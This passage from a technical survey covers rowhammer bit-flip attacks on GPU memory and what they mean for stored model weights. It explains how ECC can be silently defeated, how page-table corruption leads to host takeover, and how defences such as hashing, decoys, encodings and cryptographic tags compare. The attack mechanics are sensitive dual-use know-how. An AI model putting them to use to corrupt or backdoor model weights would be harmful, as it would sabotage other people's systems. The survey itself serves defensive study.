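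Of the 94 detected errors, 26 were suitable, as was the silent one. The silent error is much more useful because the GPU keeps running and the attacker has no deadline. Lin and colleagues used it to gain full control of the host even with the IOMMU on. With a detected error, they succeeded only when the IOMMU was off. In that case, they needed less than a millisecond to give the attacking program full privileges on the CPU, and the program kept them after the GPU crashed. This version assumes that the attacker already knows where the operating system keeps a certain record, which earlier research suggests is possible.

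For the ECC-on attack, the researchers assumed that the attacker had the GPU to themselves. On a shared card, other users' programs would make it harder to predict where page tables end up. The result comes from one card, and the version that works with the IOMMU on comes from a single triple flip on that card. An A6000 with ECC on may not be safe, but we don't know how many such cards have a suitable triple flip.

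### What this means for model weights

These studies of ECC produced crashes, a corrupted key and corrupted page tables, but none changed a model's weights. They don't show how hard it would be to change a chosen weight in memory with ECC on.

An attacker who hammers blindly, hoping for a silent error in the weights, is likely to cause many crashes first. On the A6000, there were 94 crashes and one silent error. With only one silent error, that ratio is very uncertain, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 17 to several thousand crashes per silent error. If the weights are in FP16, the error's four wrong bits fall among eight neighbouring weights, with roughly a one in four chance that at least one is a top exponent bit. The attacker could therefore expect several hundred crashes before silently ruining a model, and anyone running the model would notice long before then.

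Mapping the weak cells first would avoid most of the crashes, but a weak cell flips only if it holds the right value. The researchers can choose test data that leaves all the weak cells ready to flip, but an attacker can't choose the victim's weights. If each of three weak cells holds the right value half the time, all three will flip in one placement out of eight. In three out of eight, exactly two will flip and the GPU will probably crash. An attacker who knows the weights can predict the outcome and wait for a better placement, but this leaves fewer places to put the model.

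The *GPUThor* counts allow a rough estimate of how few. The A5000 had two triple flips in a quarter of a gigabyte, or eight per gigabyte, and each would leave four wrong bits if the ECC repaired it wrongly. If the attacker can place a model in steps of 256 bytes, as in *GPUHammer*, a gigabyte would offer about 0.002 usable positions for flipping one exact weight bit:

8 triple flips × 4 wrong bits ÷ 2,048 bit positions per step × 1/8 ≈ 0.002

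The same calculation with ECC off gave 92 positions. With ECC on, even an attacker who mapped all 24 GB would have only about a 5% chance of finding one, and the other three wrong bits might spoil the attack. The estimate depends on two triple flips, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of five, but that error would be tiny compared with the difference between 0.002 and 92. ECC is a strong defence against an attacker who needs to flip a particular weight bit directly, even on the most vulnerable card in the study.

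Error-correcting memory (ECC) is a much weaker defence against an attacker who targets page tables. This attacker chooses what the page tables contain, so all the weak cells can hold the values they need to flip. The attacker can also make many copies of the same entry, and 25 of its 128 bits are useful targets. After a silent error, the attacker could rewrite any weight, just as they could with ECC off, although Lin and colleagues didn't do this to a model.

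A detected error is less useful for changing a model. The reset clears the GPU's memory, so any change made during the last 10 milliseconds would be lost and the owner has to reload the weights. A model that used a corrupted weight during that time probably couldn't return its answer, because the CPU can't request it. To make a lasting change, the attacker would have to take over the host and alter the stored weight file. The IOMMU should prevent that if it blocks this version of the attack.

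ECC also makes an untargeted attack less harmful for most owners. On an A6000 with ECC off, one flip can make a model useless while the program keeps running. With ECC on, the attacker can still interrupt the service by crashing the card, but the crash alerts the owner, who can reload an undamaged model.

### Costs, default settings and Nvidia's advice

On these cards, ECC's check bits take up 6.25% as much memory as the data they protect, or nearly 3 GB on a 48 GB A6000. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) also found that ECC can slow machine-learning models on the A6000 by up to 10%. The lost memory and the slowdown both give owners a reason to leave ECC off, especially if a model only just fits in memory.

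ECC is off by default on the A6000, and it was off on all three cards that Lin and colleagues rented for *GPUThor*. A customer who rents such a card may have no control over ECC, its most useful defence against rowhammer. Nvidia's newer Hopper and Blackwell data-centre cards come with on-die ECC enabled, according to *Rowhammer Is Coming For Your NVIDIA HPC Cards* (Hellstrom, 2025).

Nvidia first responded to *GPUHammer* with an advisory, which IUCC's *Nvidia warns its GPUs*, quoting The Register, dates to 9 July 2025. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the advisory urged customers to turn on system-level ECC (Nvidia's name for the kind that owners can switch on), and this was good advice at the time.

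The *GPUThor* researchers told Nvidia about the new attack on 29 April 2026. Nvidia published a second notice on 21 August, according to The Next Web. OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among research institutions, summarises its advice for its members:

- Turn on ECC wherever the card supports it, but don't treat it as a complete defence.
- Turn on the IOMMU and check that it restricts the GPU's access to CPU memory.
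- Use data-centre products where security matters most.
- Watch for memory errors, unexpected GPU resets and replaced rows.
- Review which users and programs share a GPU.

OSG adds that a driver update alone can't fully fix the problem, because the weakness is in the hardware.

Nvidia's advice about the IOMMU is sound but may reassure owners too much. OSG reports that, according to Nvidia, a properly configured IOMMU can "block or substantially limit" the demonstrated route to the host. It blocks the version of the attack that uses detected errors, which were 94 of the 95 that Lin and colleagues recorded, but not the version that used the silent error. It also doesn't protect weights in the GPU's own memory.

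Monitoring should work well against a careless attacker, since hammering a vulnerable card with ECC on causes many corrected errors and regular crashes. But the card counts a triple flip as an ordinary corrected error and doesn't replace the row. Lin and colleagues also found that the corrected-error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then largely stops, so an owner who checks only the total could miss an ongoing attack.

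The evidence on the A100 supports Nvidia's preference for data-centre products, but not very strongly. Nobody has reported a rowhammer flip on an A100. The *GPUHammer* team found none in a small test, and The Next Web reports that Nvidia found none on cards with HBM2e, the memory in the A100, when it used the *GPUThor* patterns. (The Next Web also says that the researchers found no flips on GDDR7, but their paper lists no test of it.)

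Lin and colleagues make only a conditional claim about the A100, though The Next Web also cites a BleepingComputer report that privilege escalation "can still work" on it. The A100 can confine a detected error to the program that ran into it, which would make it harder for an attacker to crash other people's programs. But its ECC is still at the SECDED level, so three flips in one block could silently corrupt data there too. Lin and colleagues don't show that anyone can produce those flips on an A100, but if someone finds a way to flip many bits in HBM2e, the card's ECC will probably fail in the same way as the A6000's.

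The researchers plan to publish the *GPUThor* code on 15 November 2026, the first day of the conference where they will present the paper. The code was still private in early October. Its release will let other teams test more cards with ECC on and measure how often silent errors occur, but it will also make the attack easier to carry out.

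## Checking and isolating weights beyond error correction

ECC checks only that a block's data bits and check bits are consistent with each other. Memory integrity is the stronger guarantee that a program reads back exactly what a legitimate program last wrote. A block can pass the ECC check and still contain data its owner never wrote.

This happens when hammering flips enough bits at once, as in the silent error on the A6000. The rules for calculating check bits contain no secret key, so an attacker who works them out can predict which sets of flips will pass the check. A stronger code raises the number of flips needed but takes up more memory. *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for a common family of codes. By that formula, a 64-byte block needs up to about 10 check bits for each flip the code can correct, so correcting eight flips would take about 16%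 extra memory.

No error-correcting code (ECC) helps against an attacker who has gained write access by corrupting a page table. When the attacker overwrites a weight, the memory controller calculates new check bits for the new value, so ECC treats the attacker's value as correct.

### Hashing the weights

A hash function turns any amount of data into a short number that almost certainly changes if the data changes. The owner can hash a trusted copy of the model, store the result somewhere safe and compare it with the hash of the copy in use.

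Checking the weights adds the least overhead when it's done as the model loads. The check then catches a weight file that someone altered on disk or in transit, but not a bit that flips afterwards. It can also catch some earlier rowhammer damage. Abumandour and colleagues note that *DeepHammer* and the backdoor attack by Tol and colleagues flipped bits in the copy of the weight file that Linux keeps in memory. A flip isn't a write, so Linux doesn't detect that this copy now differs from the file on disk. If the owner just reloads the model after a failed check, Linux may supply the same corrupted copy.

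To catch later flips, the owner has to repeat the check while the model runs. A language model with 70 billion 16-bit weights takes up 140 GB. Reading all of it at 1 TB/s takes 0.14 seconds, so one check a minute uses 0.14 ÷ 60, or about 0.23%, of the memory bandwidth. A flip between checks can go unnoticed for up to a minute.

| Time between checks | Share of bandwidth used | Longest time a flip goes unnoticed |
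| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 second | 14% | About 1 second |
| 10 seconds | 1.4% | About 10 seconds |
| 1 minute | 0.23% | About 1 minute |
| 1 hour | 0.004% | About 1 hour |

Checking the weights every minute adds little overhead. Most language models read all their weights at each step of generating text, so the check adds about as much memory traffic as one extra step in every 430. Calculating the hash also takes some processor time.

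Whether a minute between checks is short enough depends on the attack. If the attacker only wants to ruin the model, the owner loses a minute of service plus the time to reload. An attacker who has made a targeted change may need only one answer from the model, and can get it within a minute. To guard against this, the owner could hold back important answers until the weights pass the next check.

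In *HASHTAG*, Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021) avoid the wait by checking the weights during each inference. To keep this fast, they hash only the layers they expect an attacker to choose. Their hash uses a table that lists the numbers from 0 to 255 in random order. For each 8-bit weight in a layer, the program combines the weight with the current hash value and looks up the result in the table to get the next hash value.

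If one weight changes, the check always detects it, because every table entry is different and the changed hash can't match the original again. If two or more weights in a layer change, a later change can cancel out an earlier one, with a probability of about 1 in 256. The attacker can't plan for this, because the owner keeps secret the order in which the weights are hashed. In tests on image classifiers, the method detected every attack and raised no false alarms.

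HASHTAG's weak point is its choice of which layers to check. Javaheripi and Koushanfar didn't test random flips because earlier work had found them ineffective. But random flips in a quantized model's few high-precision numbers do a lot of damage, and Abumandour and colleagues argue that their attack on those numbers would get past HASHTAG, although they didn't test this. The owner could detect such flips by hashing those numbers too, which would add almost no overhead because there are so few of them.

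An earlier method called RADAR stores a checksum of two or three bits for each group of weights. Javaheripi and Koushanfar point out that some pairs of flips cancel out in a checksum. When RADAR finds a bad group, it sets that group's weights to zero. According to *Crossfire* (2025), this does further damage if there are many flips.

### Decoys, codes and activity counters

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *NeuroPots*, add decoy neurons to attract attackers who search for bits by gradient, so the defender has to check only the decoys. The method still requires checksums or a secure place to keep the original values, according to *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions* (2025). *Crossfire* adds that it can't detect changes to other neurons. This matters for rowhammer because the attacker may be unable to flip the bits that the search ranks highest.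 If no decoy lies on a flippable cell, the attacker will have to use other weights and will avoid the decoys without knowing about them.

The *DeepNcode* encoding method makes each change to a weight take more bit flips, but it doesn't detect anything. Turning −1 into 7 takes one flip in ordinary 4-bit storage and seven in the 7-bit code that Velčický and colleagues describe.

The reported benefit comes from counting how many flips the changes made by known attacks on unprotected models would need in the code, not from a new search on the encoded models. An attacker who knew about the code would look for changes that need fewer flips. According to the paper's table, turning −1 into 6 takes only three flips, and it should do nearly as much damage as turning it into 7. Against this attacker, the 7-bit code multiplies the flips needed for a change by three instead of seven. The 8-bit and 9-bit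 codes raise the minimum to four flips.

*BARE-AI* describes circuits that monitor a model's behavior instead of checking its weights. Counters inside the chip record statistics about each layer's outputs, such as how many are close to zero, and a small classifier labels the pattern normal or abnormal. The method detected up to 98% of attacks on vision models and 74% to 95% on language models. The detection rate was highest for exponent flips and was only 70% to 75% for mantissa flips, which usually do little harm.

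False alarms are a bigger problem. Rahaman and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of 4.2% in tests with a single random flip. At that rate, a detector that checks every query separately would raise about 42,000 false alarms a day on a healthy model answering a million queries a day. A hash check on unchanged weights raises no false alarms unless the check itself malfunctions.

The accuracy and overhead figures also come from different detectors. Rahaman and colleagues measured accuracy with a combination of three machine-learning models running in software. They estimated the time, energy and chip area needed by a much smaller neural network that would fit on the chip, and they don't report that network's accuracy.

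When the system finds an attack, it resets unusually large or small weights to the layer's average. This raised one language model's accuracy only from 22% to 27%, compared with 67.3% for the undamaged model. The results for vision models are hard to interpret because, for what appears to be the same attack on ResNet-18, accuracy after repair is 94.1% in one table and 46.9% in another. Reloading a clean copy of the model would be a more reliable repair in either case.

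### Cryptographic tags and encryption

A cryptographic tag is a hash that depends on a secret key. The memory controller calculates and stores a tag for each block it writes, then checks the tag whenever it reads the block. An attacker without the key can't work out which flips would produce a valid tag. With a 64-bit tag, a corrupted block would pass by chance about once in 18 billion billion attempts. The controller checks every block before the processor uses it, whereas periodic hashing leaves time between checks when the processor can use corrupted weights.

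Tags alone don't stop someone from putting back an old block and its old tag. To prevent this, the controller can include a version number in the tag, but then it must protect those numbers too. A hash tree does this by hashing blocks in groups, then hashing those hashes in groups, until one value remains, which the processor keeps on the chip. If each group has eight members, a tree over 140 GB in 64-byte blocks has about 11 levels, and checking one block can require reading hashes from several of them.

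Model weights don't need such a tree. They stay the same while the model runs, so the owner can use a new key each time the model loads. A Rowhammer attacker also can't restore an old block at will. A tree is mainly useful against someone who can control the memory hardware directly.

The memory the tags take up matters more. An 8-byte tag on every 64 bytes adds 12.5%, or 17.5 GB for the 140 GB model. One tag for every 4 KB would add less than 0.3 GB, but the controller would have to read all 4 KB to check any part of it. That is reasonable for weights, because a model usually reads them in long stretches.

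The table compares the methods. The costs for NeuroPots come from the survey of earlier defences by Velčický and colleagues.

| Method | What it detects | When | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hash at loading | Any change made before the check | Once | One reading of the file |
| Hash every minute | Any change to the weights that is still there | Within a minute | 0.23% of bandwidth in the example |
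| HASHTAG | Changes in selected layers | During each inference | Under 1.3 KB of storage and 1% of running time |
| NeuroPots | Changes to decoys | While the model runs | Under 10% of running time, up to 1.3% more memory |
| DeepNcode | Nothing, but raises the number of flips needed | Not applicable | 50% to 125% more memory for weights |
| BARE-AI | Unusual activity inside the model | During each inference | A new chip design, about 10% more running time |
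| Cryptographic tags | Almost any change to a tagged block | Before each use | New hardware, 12.5% more memory in the 64-byte example |

Encryption without tags hides the weights but doesn't protect their integrity. Memory encryption usually works on 16-byte blocks, each holding eight FP16 weights. If rowhammer flips one bit of an encrypted block, the whole block decrypts to effectively random bits. There is then about a 93% chance that at least one of the eight weights has a magnitude of 256 or more, or is infinite or "not a number". In unencrypted memory, most single flips in FP16 weights have no noticeable effect, so encryption alone could make it easier to ruin a model.

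Encrypting the weights makes a targeted change much harder, because the attacker can't choose the new values. But this depends on the type of encryption. Some schemes combine each bit of data with a secret bit, so a flip in the encrypted data flips the same bit of the weight.

### Separating customers and programs

The operator can also isolate the victim's memory from the attacker. Giving each customer a whole GPU removes the easiest route of attack, and owners of large models often have whole GPUs anyway. The 140 GB model in the example would fill most of two 80 GB H100s.

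This does not protect against untrusted programs that the customer runs. Such a program could still corrupt the GPU's page tables and take over the machine, as Lin and colleagues did in *GPUThor*. However, all the attacks described so far require running code on the machine, and sending queries to a model is not enough.

When several customers share a GPU, Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU mode can keep one customer's rows away from another's by dividing memory by channel. The A30, A100 and H100 have this mode, but the A6000 doesn't.

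Abumandour and colleagues describe several systems that physically separate data in CPU memory. ZebRAM puts unused guard rows between rows that hold data. Citadel separates the memory of different programs, which takes up 7.2% more memory on average. A single guard row is not always enough, since attackers have also flipped bits by hammering from two rows away. CATT and SoftTRR protect only the operating system's memory or page tables, so they leave model weights exposed. Similar protection for GPU page tables would still help, because it would block the attacks that let someone rewrite a whole model after one flip.

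### Confidential computing

Confidential computing protects a customer's data from whoever operates the machine. The main versions for virtual machines on server CPUs, AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, encrypt the customer's memory and restrict what the host's software can do to it.

SEV-SNP and TDX differ in how they handle physical flips. SEV-SNP doesn't attach cryptographic tags to the data, so a flip that gets past ECC produces a scrambled block. TDX has an optional mode that stores a 28-bit tag for each 64 bytes. A corrupted block would pass this check about once in 268 million attempts. A failed check stops the virtual machine, so an attacker could still interrupt the service, which neither system tries to prevent.

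Nvidia introduced confidential computing for GPUs with the H100. The GPU proves to the customer that it is genuine, encrypts data sent to and from the CPU, and blocks the host from its protected memory. But it doesn't encrypt the HBM where the weights are stored or attach cryptographic tags to it. Nobody has shown that rowhammer works on this memory, but if it does, only ECC and the chip's own defences would protect the weights. None of the cards on which researchers have flipped bits in GPU memory offers confidential computing.

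Confidential computing is still useful against the later stages of an attack. Someone who takes over the host can normally read and change every customer's data, but confidential computing is designed to prevent this. It offers less protection from a bit flip that corrupts a weight directly.

### Counting activations

Better memory chips could prevent the flips. With refresh management, the memory controller counts the activations in each bank and, when the count reaches a limit, gives the chip extra time to refresh the rows at risk. The chip still has to identify those rows, so an attacker who can make its tracker pick the wrong ones may be able to waste some of this time.

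Per-row activation counting gives every row its own counter. When a counter reaches its limit, the chip signals the controller to pause and refreshes the neighbouring rows during the pause. Decoys can't hide an aggressor by filling up a small tracker, because every row is counted. The limit has to be well below the rowhammer threshold, because a victim row can have aggressors on both sides and more activations can happen before the pause begins. Updating the counters also slows memory down. Counting activations doesn't by itself stop RowPress, which holds a row open for a long time instead of opening it often.

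The timing attacks described earlier suggest that some GPUs with GDDR6 already use refresh management. JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory standards, added per-row counting to DDR5 in 2024 and included it in LPDDR6 in 2025, but the chips on sale may not have it. In 2026 Abumandour and colleagues still list per-row counting among the defences that require new hardware, so owners of existing cards can't add it with a software update.

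### How far to trust tests with emulated flips

The published tests of HASHTAG, DeepNcode and BARE-AI all used emulated flips, or calculations based on them.

Simulated bit flips fairly test whether a hash detects a given change to the weights, because a wrong bit produces the same hash whether software or Rowhammer flipped it. The results are misleading only if real attackers change something that the tests left out.

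Emulated tests overstate how well a defence works if the simulated attacker doesn't adapt to it. Abumandour and colleagues tested two defences against their attack on high-precision numbers. One was Ranger, which limits each layer's outputs to the range seen in training. They tested it on five image classifiers and a network that recognises spoken commands. Ranger didn't change the attack's success rate on any of the six, because integer networks already limit their outputs in nearly the same way. With stricter limits, the attack still succeeded in at least 96.8% of runs on five networks, but its success rate on the sixth, ResNet50, fell from 89.8% to 66.5%.

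DeepDyve, the other defence, runs a smaller model alongside the main one and repeats the calculation when they disagree. After 20 flips in each model, it raised an alarm on more than 96% of inputs. Repeating the calculation makes sense for a brief fault, such as one caused by a neutron, but these flips were lasting changes to the weights, so it produced the same wrong answers.

Rahaman and colleagues tested attackers who tried to keep the monitored statistics normal. Their system still detected at least 93.8% of these attacks on vision models, but these tests also used the larger software detector.

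Emulation can also make a defence such as DeepNcode look weaker than it is, because the emulated attacker can flip bits that rowhammer can't reach. In the DDR3 memory that Tol and colleagues profiled, about 0.036% of cells could flip. If 4-bit weights filled all 128 MB of that memory and half of the flippable cells flipped in the direction the attacker needs, rowhammer could flip the top bit of about 48,000 weights.

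With the 7-bit code, the same memory holds about 153 million weights, and each can change into seven other values with three flips. If flips are independent, the expected number of these changes that rowhammer could make is

153 million × 7 × (0.000356 × 0.5)³ ≈ 0.006

Real bit flips cluster, so the true number could be much higher. Even if it were 100 times higher, the attacker would probably find no usable weight. The code triples the effort an emulated attack takes, but could make a direct rowhammer attack on this memory almost impossible.

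Error correction doesn't stop an attacker who can rewrite memory after corrupting a page table, because the attacker can write a different valid codeword. A hash check would detect the new weights, but only if the attacker couldn't also change the expected hash or the program that checks it. The checker therefore has to be somewhere the attacker can't write, such as on-chip memory or another machine. If it runs on the same host, an attacker who has taken over that host can make it report that nothing is wrong.

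Hashing the weights also can't detect flips in the code that uses them. *BitShield*, which describes a defence for models compiled into stand-alone programs, reports that defences designed for ordinary machine-learning frameworks can't protect these programs. An owner could hash the program code as well. Activity counters might detect a code flip that makes a model produce gibberish, since the flip would probably disturb the model's internal values, but Rahaman and colleagues tested only changes to weights.
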